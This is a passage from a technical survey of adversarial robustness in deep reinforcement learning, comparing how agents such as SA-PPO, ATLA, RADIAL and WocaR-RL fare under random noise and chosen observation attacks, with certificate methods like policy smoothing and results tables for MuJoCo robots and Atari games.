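Another option is to keep several policies and choose between them during use. Policy D can be dropped because B is better on both scores. The other three are non-dominated, meaning that if one beats another on one score, it does worse on the other. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, build a small set of such policies during training, comparing them across different attacks. During use, a bandit algorithm tries the policies and shifts towards those that have earned the most reward. They report better results on simulated robots than earlier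 defences, both with and without attacks.

The designer then does not have to guess how often attacks will occur. But the algorithm needs time to learn which policy works, and it learns only after losing reward. If attacks are rare, it may settle on policy A before the first attack. That may be acceptable in a video game but not in a car, where the first successful attack could be fatal.

### Choosing the weight

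If each episode is either free of attacks or under the strongest one, the weight $w$ in a mixed score can be read as the probability of an attack, and the mixed score is the expected return. In the 2021 HalfCheetah results from the first section, taking each agent's lowest score under attack, the vanilla agent has a higher expected return than SA-PPO unless more than 52% of episodes are attacked. In the 2025 results, which compare the same two methods, the threshold is 14%. A designer who expected attacks in a third of episodes would therefore choose the vanilla agent based on the 2021 results and SA-PPO based on the 2025 results.

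The probability of an attack, unlike the amount of sensor noise, may also depend on how well the policy handles it, because attackers look for targets they can break. A designer who accepts poor worst-case performance because attacks are rare may therefore make them more common.

Even when the weights match the true probability of an attack, a mixed score can hide a very low score under attack. On the highway task, RADIAL scored 28.6 without an attack and 2.4 against the learned adversary, while RAD-DRN scored 24.9 and 22.7. With a weight of 10% on the attack, RADIAL has the higher mixed score, 26.0 to 24.7, although the adversary removes more than 90% of its return. RADIAL is the right choice if only the average matters, as it might in a game. If a low score means a crash, the designer may instead want to set a minimum for the worst case and choose the agent with the highest natural return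 among those that meet it. Only a certificate can confirm that an agent meets such a minimum, and current certificates may be too loose to do so.

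## Whether tolerance of random noise protects against chosen errors

Testing an agent with random noise takes little compute, while finding its worst case can require training hundreds of adversaries. Doing well on the first test usually isn't reliable evidence that an agent will do well on the second. An adversary can push every part of an observation in the most harmful direction, choose when to attack, and find rare weaknesses that random errors almost never hit. Tolerance of random noise does provide a guarantee against chosen errors in one case, when the agent adds noise to its own observations, but that guarantee is usually small.

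### Many small errors in the same direction

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions by the sign of a score, which is a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers it observes:

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i x_i,\qquad w_i=\pm1.$$

An adversary who may change each number by up to $\varepsilon$ moves all of them in the direction that hurts, so the score shifts by $\varepsilon d$. Uniform noise over the same range pushes some terms up and others down, and most of the effect cancels. Each error has a variance of $\varepsilon^2/3$, so the standard deviation of the sum is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$. The adversary's shift is larger than this typical random shift by a factor of

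$$\frac{\varepsilon d}{\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}}=\sqrt{3d}.$$

A HalfCheetah observation contains 17 numbers, so the adversary shifts the score about 7 times as far as noise typically does. With the usual budget of 0.15, the adversary shifts it by 2.55 and noise typically shifts it by 0.36. Only about one noise draw in 10,000 would shift the score in the harmful direction by at least half as much as the adversary does.

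An Atari agent that sees an 84 × 84 image observes 7,056 numbers, and an adversary shifts the score about 145 times as far as random noise does. If each pixel can change by one grey level, or 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adversary shifts the score by 27.7 and noise shifts it by about 0.19. An action that leads by 5 points would be safe from the noise but not from the adversary.

The adversary's advantage is largest when the weights are equal. In general the factor is $\sqrt3\,\sum_i|w_i|\big/\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which falls to $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, if the score depends on only one number.

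Over very small changes in its input, a neural network behaves almost like a weighted sum, with its gradient as the weights. Over larger changes the gradient changes too, so the adversary may need several small steps to find the best direction. Noise may also stop cancelling, because errors in opposite directions can both lower the score if it curves downward around the true observation. The number of inputs then no longer determines the factor, although the most harmful observation within the budget is still at least as bad as any that noise produces within that budget. Even a large shift in the score does harm only if it changes the action and the new action earns less.

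### Choosing the moment

Random errors can also cancel over time. If false readings make a car drift sideways by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step and nothing corrects the drift, an adversary can move the car by $\varepsilon T$ after $T$ steps, while independent uniform errors typically move it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{T/3}$. Over 1,000 steps, the adversary moves it about 55 times as far. Real agents correct their course, which makes random errors even less harmful because later readings show roughly where the agent is, but an adversary can keep hiding the drift. A sensor stuck at a constant offset is an intermediate case, because nobody chose the error but it doesn't cancel.

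An adversary can also save its perturbations for the steps where they would do the most harm. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, built such an attack for an adversary whose total perturbation over an episode is limited. At each step, it compares the agent's estimated value for its preferred action with that of the worst action a false observation could trigger, and attacks only if the difference exceeds a threshold. In Pong, it can wait until the ball is near the agent's paddle, whereas random noise is just as strong when the ball is moving away.

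Finally, an adversary can steer the agent into worse behavior than random noise would. On Ant, the strongest earlier attack made Zhang and colleagues' vanilla agent stop moving, which left it with a small positive score. Their learned adversary made it walk in the wrong direction, so it lost reward at every step. Independent errors are very unlikely to make an agent keep walking the wrong way for long.

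### Rare failures

Suppose a robot earns 5,000 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, but falls and earns nothing if it receives one of a few fatal observations. If these make up one millionth of the observations within the budget, uniform noise produces a fatal observation in about 0.1% of episodes, and the robot's average score under noise is 4,995. A test of 50 episodes would have a 95% chance of showing no falls, and a test would need about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of showing at least one. An adversary can show the robot a fatal observation at the first step of every episode, so the worst-case return is 0.

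Averaging over several kinds of test can hide a weakness. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four simulated robots, which share one neural network, to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid. Each robot sees only the 5 × 5 block of cells around it, and a robot that makes a wrong move can block the others. With ordinary PPO training, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals when their observations were accurate. Across 21 tests with noise or attacks, an average of 73.3% reached their goals, but in the worst test only 3 of 120 robots (2.5%) did.

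Ahmed attributes the 2.5% to the fast gradient sign method with a limit of 0.20 per input. With the same limit, 72.5% of the robots still succeeded against a more thorough attack that took ten smaller steps from each of five random starting points. These results are hard to reconcile, since the more thorough attack should normally do at least as much harm. They are another reason to take the lowest score from several attacks.

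### Noise and attacks on the same agents

The HalfCheetah agents in the first section ranked differently under noise and under attack. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests on three other simulated robots in 2021. The table gives the number of values each robot observes and the perturbation budget.

| Robot | Values observed | Budget | Agent | Accurate observations | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
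|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | Vanilla PPO | 3167 | 2101 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | SA-PPO | 3705 | 2710 | 1130 | 1076 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | Vanilla PPO | 4472 | 3007 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | SA-PPO | 4487 | 4867 | 3808 | 2908 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | Vanilla PPO | 5687 | 5261 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | SA-PPO | 4292 | 4986 | 3412 | 2511 |

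Ant is the clearest case of agents tolerating random noise but not chosen errors. With random noise, the vanilla agent lost only 7% of its score and still did better than SA-PPO, but the learned adversary made its score negative. SA-PPO scored higher with noise than without it, so a noise test would have revealed no weakness. Yet the learned adversary cut SA-PPO's score by 41%, and the later PA-AD attack made it negative.

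On Hopper and Walker2d, SA-PPO was better under both noise and attack, but on Ant and HalfCheetah the agent that did better under noise did worse under attack. Performance under noise therefore predicted the more robust agent on only two of the four robots, which is no better than chance.

The adversary lowered the vanilla agent's score by 2.4 times as many points as noise did on Hopper, 2.3 times as many on Walker2d and 15 times as many on Ant. The argument about direction predicts a wider gap on Ant, because Ant observes far more values. But the budgets also differ, and most of Ant's observed values are zero, so the comparison supports the argument only weakly.

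The critic-based attack was weak on HalfCheetah, and on Hopper it harmed SA-PPO less than noise did. SA-PPO scored 3789 on Hopper under the attack and 2710 under noise.

In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) asked whether some ordinary training methods produce agents that tolerate both random and chosen errors. They compared five methods, without any special training for robustness, on five simulated robots. The first tests added simple errors to observations or actions, some in random directions and others always pushing each value towards zero or away from it. The second tests used gradients to choose the errors.

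Soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, a refinement of DDPG, held up best against the simple errors. TD3 and DDPG were the most sensitive to gradient attacks on observations. SAC was about as robust as the others to these attacks, but its score dropped sharply when a gradient attack changed its actions even slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that SAC and TD3 tolerate simple errors because both use two critics to avoid overestimating values and both have some randomness built into training, but they did not test this explanation.

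The study's rankings are more useful than the sizes of its losses, because the budget is defined differently in the two sets of tests. TD3's result is also uncertain, since it is ranked among the most sensitive methods under gradient attacks on observations in one part of the paper but described as the most robust overall under both sets of tests in another. Some of the simple errors were not random, and those that pushed values towards zero generally did the most harm. Even so, a method's tolerance of simple errors was a poor guide to its performance under gradient attacks.

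### A precedent from control theory

Control engineers met a similar problem in the 1970s. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control gives the controller with the lowest average quadratic cost for a linear system with Gaussian noise. A Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, and the controller acts on the estimate as if it were the true state.

If the controller can measure the true state, this kind of design has a guaranteed safety margin. With a single actuator, the system stays stable at any actuator strength above half of what the designer assumed. John Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, showed that the guarantee disappears once the controller has to rely on the filter's estimate of the state.

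Doyle's example has two state variables, a control $u$ and a measurement $y$:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

Here $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $\sigma_w$, and $v$ is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$. The optimal controller is $u=-f(\hat x_1+\hat x_2)$, where $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ are the filter's estimates. When a measurement differs from the filter's prediction, the filter changes both estimates at a rate of $g$ times the difference. The two gains are

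$$f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad g=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma_w}.$$

Now suppose the actuator is $m$ times as strong as the designer assumed. The system can be stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. Two of these coefficients are

$$f+g-4+2(m-1)fg\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+(1-m)fg,$$

so $m$ must satisfy

$$1-\frac{f+g-4}{2fg}<m<1+\frac{1}{fg}.$$

If $q$ and $\sigma_w$ are both 60, then $f=g=10$. The controller is optimal under Gaussian noise, but the system becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1% too strong or more than 8% too weak. Increasing $q$ and $\sigma_w$ can make this range arbitrarily narrow. A sensor that reads 1% too high affects the loop's stability in the same way as an actuator that is 1% too strong.

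The error in Doyle's example is proportional to the signal, unlike the errors of an adversary with a fixed budget. But the reason for the failure is similar, because minimising an average cost under one noise model does not guarantee tolerance of errors outside that model.

Results like this one helped to spur the development of H-infinity control, which George Zames proposed in the early 1980s. LQG control minimises the system's average response to noise over all frequencies. H-infinity control minimises the largest factor by which any disturbance can be amplified:

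$$\sup_{w\neq0}\frac{\lVert z\rVert_2}{\lVert w\rVert_2},$$

where $w$ is the disturbance, $z$ the resulting error, and the norms measure their total energy. A limit on this factor also guarantees stability against every modelling error below a certain size. Control engineers thus ended up with separate design methods for average noise and for the worst case.

### Turning noise into a guarantee

An agent gains some protection against an adversary by adding noise to its own observations after the adversary has changed them. The adversary can then only shift the centre of the noise. If the shift is small compared with the spread of the noise, the agent receives much the same mixture of observations as without an attack, so its results cannot change much. This is the idea behind randomised smoothing, a method from image classification that Kumar and colleagues extended to the total reward of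 an episode.

Their method, policy smoothing, has four steps:

1. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation, both in training and in use.
2. The tester runs many episodes without an adversary and records the returns. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes.
3. For a chosen return $\nu$, the tester calculates how often the agent reached it, and subtracts a margin for sampling error. This gives a probability $p$ that is very likely to be no higher than the true one.
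4. The following bound then holds for every adversary whose errors over the whole episode have a combined size of at most $B$:

$$\Pr(\text{return}\ge\nu\text{ under attack})\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

The combined size is the square root of the sum of all the squared errors. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. If the agent wins 95% of its games under its own noise, its guaranteed win rate is 87% when $B$ is half of $\sigma$, 74% when $B$ equals $\sigma$, and 36% when $B$ is twice $\sigma$. Repeating the calculation for every possible return gives a lower bound on the average return.

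The proof for images doesn't carry over directly, because an adversary in a game can react. The agent's actions reveal something about the noise the agent added earlier, and the adversary can use this to choose its next error. The noise and the adversary's errors together then no longer follow a Gaussian shifted by a fixed amount. Kumar and colleagues proved that reacting doesn't weaken the guarantee. The bound for any adversary is the same as for one that puts all its allowed error into a single number in the first observation.

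The bound also cannot be improved without further assumptions about the task or the policy. Kumar and colleagues give a one-step example in which the agent earns a reward if the first number it observes is below a threshold. An adversary who raises that number by $B$ reduces the chance of a reward to exactly the guaranteed level.

In the experiments, the guaranteed scores for Pong and for balancing a pole on a cart were higher than the measured scores of undefended agents under attack. The Pong game lasted only one point, or about 100 steps. Smoothed agents also scored much higher under an actual attack than the guarantee, but the guarantee may have been loose for these tasks or the attack may have been weak.

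Kumar and colleagues found that the guarantees for a full game of Pong weakened as the game grew longer. A calculation for HalfCheetah shows why. An error of 0.15 in each of 17 numbers has a combined size of 0.62 at one step and 19.6 over 1,000 steps. Even a guarantee with $B$ equal to $\sigma$ would need noise with a standard deviation of 19.6, about 130 times the adversary's limit for each number. No agent could run with so much noise. The factor of 130 is $\sqrt{17\times1{,}000}$, so the growth with inputs and steps that gives the adversary its advantage also increases the noise the guarantee requires.

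### Other certificates

Wu and colleagues developed certificates for single actions as well as for whole episodes. For a single action, they average the estimated value of each action over many noisy copies of the observation. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's choice cannot change as long as the error is smaller than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(u_1)-\Phi^{-1}(u_2)\right].$$

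For example, with $\sigma=0.1$ and averages of 0.8 and 0.6, $r$ is about 0.03. More noise increases the first factor but can bring the two averages closer, so the best amount depends on the game. On Freeway, agents could play with a $\sigma$ of up to 1.0, while on Pong, values between 0.01 and 0.03 suited most agents.

The tightest certificate for a whole episode builds on this calculation. At each step, an algorithm lists every action that an error of the permitted size could trigger. It then follows every path these actions create through the game and takes the lowest return as the certificate. The method requires a game without randomness, and the number of paths can grow very quickly.

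*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) identifies a weakness in these certificates. Rescaling the averages requires the lowest and highest values the network can produce, which Wu and colleagues estimate from a sample of states. If the true range is wider, the certified error is too large. In one example, two actions with average values of 3 and −3 have a certified error of 0.086 if the range runs from −3.5 to 3.5, but only 0.007 if it runs from −10 to 10. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by counting how often each action ranks first across the noisy copies, which requires no range.

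Later work looks for better bounds on the average return. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds one directly by optimisation, instead of adding up probabilities for separate thresholds. In 2026, Li and colleagues extended this approach to a score that gives extra weight to bad outcomes:

$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta G}\big],\qquad \beta<0,$$

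where $G$ is the return. For small $\beta$, this is roughly the average return minus $|\beta|/2$ times its variance. Consider an agent that earns 100 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its average is 99, but with $\beta=-0.1$ its score is only 46. Such a score registers rare failures that an average almost hides.

Li and colleagues also trained agents to maximize this score and found that moderate caution raised the certified return, including the ordinary average. In a simulated moon landing, the guarantee improved as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. A simpler task, in which an agent decides when to repair a machine, suggests why. A cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of its condition is less likely to change the decision. An agent that is too cautious spends money on needless repairs.

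The derivation assumes that the adversary changes only the first observation, although the stated budget covers every observation. Li and colleagues argue that an early error affects everything that follows, but this does not prove that later errors can do no more harm. The theorem by Kumar and colleagues appears to fill this gap in the argument for the two types of budget used in the experiments, because it covers adversaries who spread their errors over the episode and react to what happens.

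### The cost of smoothing

A guarantee is of little use if the noise needed to get it makes the agent play badly. Sun and colleagues measured this loss of performance on three Atari games. Their scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the vanilla agent's score with accurate images. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), could change each pixel by at most 0.01 in one setting and 0.05 in the other.

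| Agent | Accurate images | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vanilla DQN | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Vanilla DQN, noise added only in use | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Vanilla DQN with a trained denoiser | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.377 |
| RADIAL | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.210 |
| RADIAL, noise added only in use | 0.310 | 0.295 | 0.240 |
| RADIAL with a trained denoiser | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.735 |

Adding noise to the observations of an already trained vanilla agent cut its ordinary score by more than half and gave no protection against these attacks. Sun and colleagues placed a second network, a denoiser, in front of the original one and trained it to recover the clean image and to support good decisions. The agent then chose its action by a vote over many noisy copies of the image, a method called smoothing. With the trained denoiser, smoothing barely reduced ordinary reward.

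An attack that ignores a smoothed agent's noise makes the agent look more robust than it is. On Freeway, a standard PGD attack lowered the smoothed agent's score from 34 to 32, while a version that included the noise in its calculations lowered it to 6.6.

In the same paper, training with noise by itself helped a good deal against an attacker who only tries to change the next action, but less against learned adversaries that plan ahead. On Walker2d and Hopper, PPO agents trained and used with smoothing scored 0.804 on average under the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, compared with 0.595 for vanilla agents. The lowest scores under any attack were closer, at 0.226 with smoothing and 0.132 without.

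Wu and colleagues found even less benefit from noise training on Freeway. Agents trained with Gaussian noise had little certified robustness, and more smoothing barely increased it, although more smoothing steadily improved the robustness of agents trained with SA-DQN or RADIAL. Noise training helps an agent behave well on average under noise, but a strong guarantee also requires the best action's estimated value to be clearly higher than that of any other action.

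A certificate can also describe a different agent from the one in use, because it holds only when noise is added. Ahmed trained one network to imitate a robust agent and to have a large certified error, which at 0.207 was the largest in the study, compared with 0.088 for ordinary PPO. Without the added noise, however, only 57.5% of its robots reached their goals with accurate observations, and 0.8% did so in the worst test. The network had learned from situations that the robust agent encountered, but its own actions led it into others. Adding the noise reduced the ordinary success rate of every agent in the study to about 65%, so Ahmed recommends using the agents without it, which leaves them with no guarantee.

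### Whether worst-case training helps with random noise

There is a stronger case that robustness to chosen errors protects against random noise. As the first section explained, a memoryless policy earns at least as much on average under noise within the budget as it does in the worst case. That worst-case reward is only a minimum, and another agent may earn more under the same noise. In the three-state example, the policy that trusts its observations earns far more than the fair coin when a tenth of them are random.

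The smoothness penalty should help with noise more directly, since it discourages the policy from reacting to small errors of any kind. Zhang and colleagues' results agree with this. Under noise, SA-PPO kept a larger share of its ordinary score than the vanilla agent on all four robots:

| Robot | Vanilla PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 66% | 73% |
| Walker2d | 67% | 108% |
| Ant | 93% | 116% |
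| HalfCheetah | 77% | 100% |

A method can keep a larger share of its ordinary score under noise and still score lower than another method. Under noise, SA-PPO scored higher on Hopper and Walker2d but lower on Ant and HalfCheetah, where its ordinary score was much lower. In the 2025 tests on HalfCheetah, the ordinary scores were almost equal, and SA-PPO scored higher under noise.

Ahmed's grid robots also benefited. The best method combined adversarial training with a penalty for policies whose chosen action lacked a clear lead over the alternatives under noise. It raised the average success rate over the 21 tests from 73.3% to 94.8%, and the worst from 2.5% to 77.5%, while ordinary success stayed at about 95%. Eleven of the tests used unstructured faults, such as Gaussian noise or a missing part of the observation, and Ahmed concludes that policies that survive gradient attacks tend to survive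 these faults too. But the training also penalised the policy for changing its behaviour under uniform noise, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of adversarial training from that of training for noise.

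## Whether protection against the worst case costs ordinary reward

Some agents defended against the worst case lost nearly all of their ordinary reward, while others lost none. A few scored higher than undefended agents when there was no attack. The loss depends on the training method, the task and the perturbation budget. The reported loss also depends on how well researchers trained the undefended agent and how hard they attacked the defended one.

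### Training on attacked observations

The simplest defence is to attack the agent's observations during training, so that it learns to cope. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO, using a critic-based attack on half or all of the training steps. They compared the resulting agents with a vanilla agent and with SA-PPO.

Each cell below gives the score with accurate observations, then the lowest score under five attacks: random noise, a critic-based attack, maximal action difference (MAD), robust Sarsa (RS), and a mixture of MAD and RS. The attack budget was 0.05 on Walker2d and 0.075 on the other two robots.

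| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vanilla PPO | 3168 / 734 | 4620 / 914 | 5271 / 884 |
| Half the steps attacked | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| All steps attacked | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |
| SA-PPO | 3523 / 1403 | 4912 / 2468 | 6624 / 6074 |

Training on attacked observations sharply reduced ordinary reward on all three robots and did not make the agents robust. On Hopper, both agents trained this way did worse under attack than the vanilla agent.

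Other versions of this training lowered ordinary scores less. DDPG agents trained with attacks on half their steps kept their ordinary scores on Ant and Walker2d and lost 18% on Hopper. But the training gave them little or no protection, and on Hopper the lowest score under attack fell from 606 to 41. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, PPO agents trained against a critic-based attack lost between 9% and 39% of their ordinary score. They scored 2755 on Hopper, so the fall to 174 in 2020 was not typical of the method.

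### Why protection can cost reward

One reason is that a strong attacker can keep an agent from learning, which led Schott and colleagues to limit their attacks. Several methods therefore introduce the adversary gradually. SA-PPO raises the perturbation budget from zero to its full size over the first three-quarters of training. SA-DQN, the version for Atari games, applies no penalty for the first 1.5 million of its 6 million training steps. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) attacks the agent from the start, and Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes needed a larger bonus for trying varied actions.

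Protection can also make an agent too cautious. In an example from *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, an agent that prepares for fog crosses a valley by a long, wide bridge instead of a short, narrow one, and loses time on clear days. Better training can't remove this delay if the agent has no way to tell whether its observations are reliable. Too much caution can also stop an agent from learning, which is the paper's explanation for why one of its methods failed on the Ant task when it trained only on attacked observations. An even mixture of attacked and accurate observations generally worked well.

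Smoothness penalties have a cost of their own, because they weaken the agent's response to real changes as well as false ones. A simple model shows how this cost grows. Suppose an observation $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the best action is $kx$, and the agent takes the action $mx$. Its average squared error with accurate observations is $(k-m)^2$. An observation error of $\varepsilon$ shifts its action by $m\varepsilon$, so a penalty with weight $\kappa$ adds $\kappa m^2\varepsilon^2$. The sum is smallest when

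$$m=\frac{k}{1+\kappa\varepsilon^2}.$$

When $\kappa\varepsilon^2$ is 0.1, the agent responds 9% less strongly to false observations, and its ordinary loss is under 1% of what it would lose by ignoring its observations. When $\kappa\varepsilon^2$ is 1, its response is half as strong and its ordinary loss rises to 25% of that amount. Light smoothing loses little ordinary reward in this model because that reward is nearly flat around its maximum, while the benefit under attack begins with even a small amount of smoothing.

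The penalty weights that Zhang and colleagues tried on Hopper in 2021 fit this pattern, although they are on a different scale. The selected weight did not reduce ordinary reward, while the heaviest cut it by more than half. The heavier penalties did not give more protection, since none of the weights gave a worst-case score as high as ATLA's.

### Penalties that cost nothing or raise the score

On Humanoid, the smoothness penalty raised the ordinary score by 26% and the lowest score under attack from 884 to 6074. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times, and SA-PPO consistently did better than vanilla PPO, so the gain was not due to a single lucky run.

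A likely explanation is regularisation, which limits a network so that it doesn't learn accidental patterns from its training data. Humanoid's observations contain 376 numbers, and the agent sees only a small sample of the possible combinations. A policy that must act alike in similar states can apply what it learns in one state to others nearby.

Still, a penalty cannot raise the highest ordinary return any policy can earn. It can only help training get closer to that maximum, so a gain also means that the vanilla agent had room to improve. With published PPO settings, the vanilla Humanoid agent scored only about 2000. Zhang and colleagues raised this to about 5000 by searching for better learning rates, while SA-PPO scored about the same with the old and new settings. If they had kept the published settings, the penalty would have appeared to triple the score.

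Weak baselines may also explain gains with DDPG. The penalty raised DDPG's ordinary score from 1487 to 2186 on Ant and from 1870 to 3318 on Walker2d. A year later, vanilla PPO scored 5687 on Ant and 4472 on Walker2d, so the penalised DDPG agents were still well below what ordinary training could achieve.

On Atari games, Zhang and colleagues attacked DQN agents with ten steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 1/255. They also ran a 50-step attack on SA-DQN. Each cell gives the score with accurate images, then the lowest score under attack.

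| Game | Vanilla DQN | DQN with half its frames attacked in training | SA-DQN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 10.1 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1308 / 56 | 1126 / 9 | 1235 / 1232 |

In Pong, the vanilla agent won every point normally but lost every point when attacked, while SA-DQN won every point in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no permitted error could have changed any of SA-DQN's actions in the test games, so this result does not depend on the strength of the attack. A change of one grey level cannot hide the ball, so an agent can be safe from such changes without giving up useful information. However, winning every point gives the maximum score of 21, so a small loss of skill would not show in the Pong results.

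Freeway shows a clearer trade-off. The SA-DQN agent in the table, trained with convex relaxation, lost 12% of its ordinary score and nothing further under attack. Another version, trained with PGD, kept an ordinary score of 33.9 but fell to 23.7 under attack.

### Learned adversaries and memory

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared seven training methods under stronger attacks, including learned adversaries. The attack budget was 0.075 on Hopper, 0.05 on Walker2d, and 0.15 on Ant and HalfCheetah. Each cell gives the ordinary score, then the lowest score under attack.

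| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vanilla PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 5687 / −872 | 7117 / −660 |
| PPO trained under critic-based attack | 2755 / 291 | 4058 / 733 | 3469 / −672 | 5241 / 447 |
| SA-PPO | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 4292 / 2511 | 3632 / 3028 |
| ATLA | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 4894 / 33 | 5417 / 2170 |
| Vanilla PPO with memory | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5696 / −513 | 5609 / −886 |
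| ATLA with memory | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5612 / 716 | 5766 / 2485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 5359 / 3765 | 6157 / 4806 |

SA-PPO lost about half its ordinary score on HalfCheetah and a quarter on Ant. But ATLA with memory and a penalty did better than SA-PPO on both robots, with and without attacks. SA-PPO's losses therefore came from its particular method and were not necessary for its level of protection.

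ATLA's effect on ordinary reward depends on the baseline. On HalfCheetah, ATLA with memory and a penalty scored 13% less than the vanilla agent without memory and 10% more than the one with memory. Both agents in the second comparison use the same kind of network, but ATLA trained for 5 million steps and the vanilla agent for only 2 million. After 2 million steps, the ATLA agent scored 5567, almost the same as the vanilla agent's 5609, so its 10% gain may come from longer training.

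The comparison is cleaner on Ant, because the vanilla agent with memory and the ATLA agent with memory and a penalty both trained for 10 million steps. The ATLA agent's ordinary score was 6% lower than the vanilla agent's (5359 against 5696), but its lowest score under attack was much higher (3765 against −513).

Each cell in the table describes the agent with median robustness out of 21. Reporting the best agent instead would select partly for luck. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 21 is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method is no better than another.

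However, the agent with median robustness may not have a typical ordinary score. Vanilla PPO's 7117 on HalfCheetah has a reported standard deviation of 98, but this measures variation between one agent's episodes, so it doesn't show how the other 20 agents scored. Zhang and colleagues also chose SA-PPO's penalty weight by worst-case score alone, so they could have selected a weight that greatly reduced ordinary reward for a small gain under attack.

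Later tests suggest that the drop in ordinary score on HalfCheetah in 2021 was unusually large. The penalty lowered PPO's score by 49% that year but by only 5% in the 2025 retest described in the first section. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* also reported a 5% drop in 2025, from 5917 to 5613.

### RADIAL and WocaR-RL

A defence may cost less if it ignores mistakes that hardly matter. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, built this idea into RADIAL. Its training loss is

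$$\kappa L_{\text{nom}}+(1-\kappa)L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{nom}}$ is the ordinary loss and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the loss under possible errors. For DQN, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the penalty on overlapping action values described earlier, with each overlap multiplied by the difference in value between the two actions. Suppose the chosen action is worth 10 and the alternatives are worth 9.8 and 2. An overlap with the first alternative has a weight of 0.2, and an overlap with the second has a weight of 8. SA-DQN's penalty makes no such distinction.

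The original tests of WocaR-RL, the method with a second critic for worst-case values, also covered both earlier defences. The attacks, which included the learned adversary PA-AD, could change each pixel by up to 3/255. Each cell again gives the ordinary score, then the lowest score under attack.

| Method | Pong | BankHeist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vanilla DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 1308 / 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 / 18.7 | 1245 / 489 |
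| RADIAL | 21.0 / 13.2 | 1178 / 508 |
| WocaR-RL | 21.0 / 19.7 | 1220 / 754 |

The defences did not visibly reduce ordinary reward in Pong, but they reduced it by 5% to 10% in BankHeist. RADIAL lost the most there despite its weighting, while WocaR-RL lost less and gave the most protection. SA-DQN's score barely fell under PGD at 1/255 but fell by more than half in these tests, where the attack budget was larger and one attack planned ahead.

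### Stronger baselines in 2025

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic* extended these comparisons to soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and often learns from fewer steps than PPO. The paper used the same budgets as the 2021 tests and added adversaries trained with SAC as well as PPO. Its own methods use the agent's critic to estimate the most harmful observation, so they don't need to train a separate adversary. The table includes one of these methods, VALT-EPS.

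| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 3018 / 871 | 3895 / 540 | 5628 / −404 | 5917 / −128 |
| PPO with penalty | 3617 / 1528 | 4323 / 281 | 5543 / 3196 | 5613 / 2839 |
| WocaR-RL with PPO | 3689 / 1575 | 4579 / 3791 | 5501 / −637 | 4388 / 1566 |
| SAC | 3199 / 2979 | 5866 / 337 | 6583 / −1953 | 10985 / −51 |
| SAC with penalty | 3237 / 2947 | 5840 / 5180 | 6790 / 68 | 6350 / 2026 |
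| VALT-EPS | 3297 / 3212 | 5901 / 3442 | 6332 / 1487 | 6027 / 4647 |

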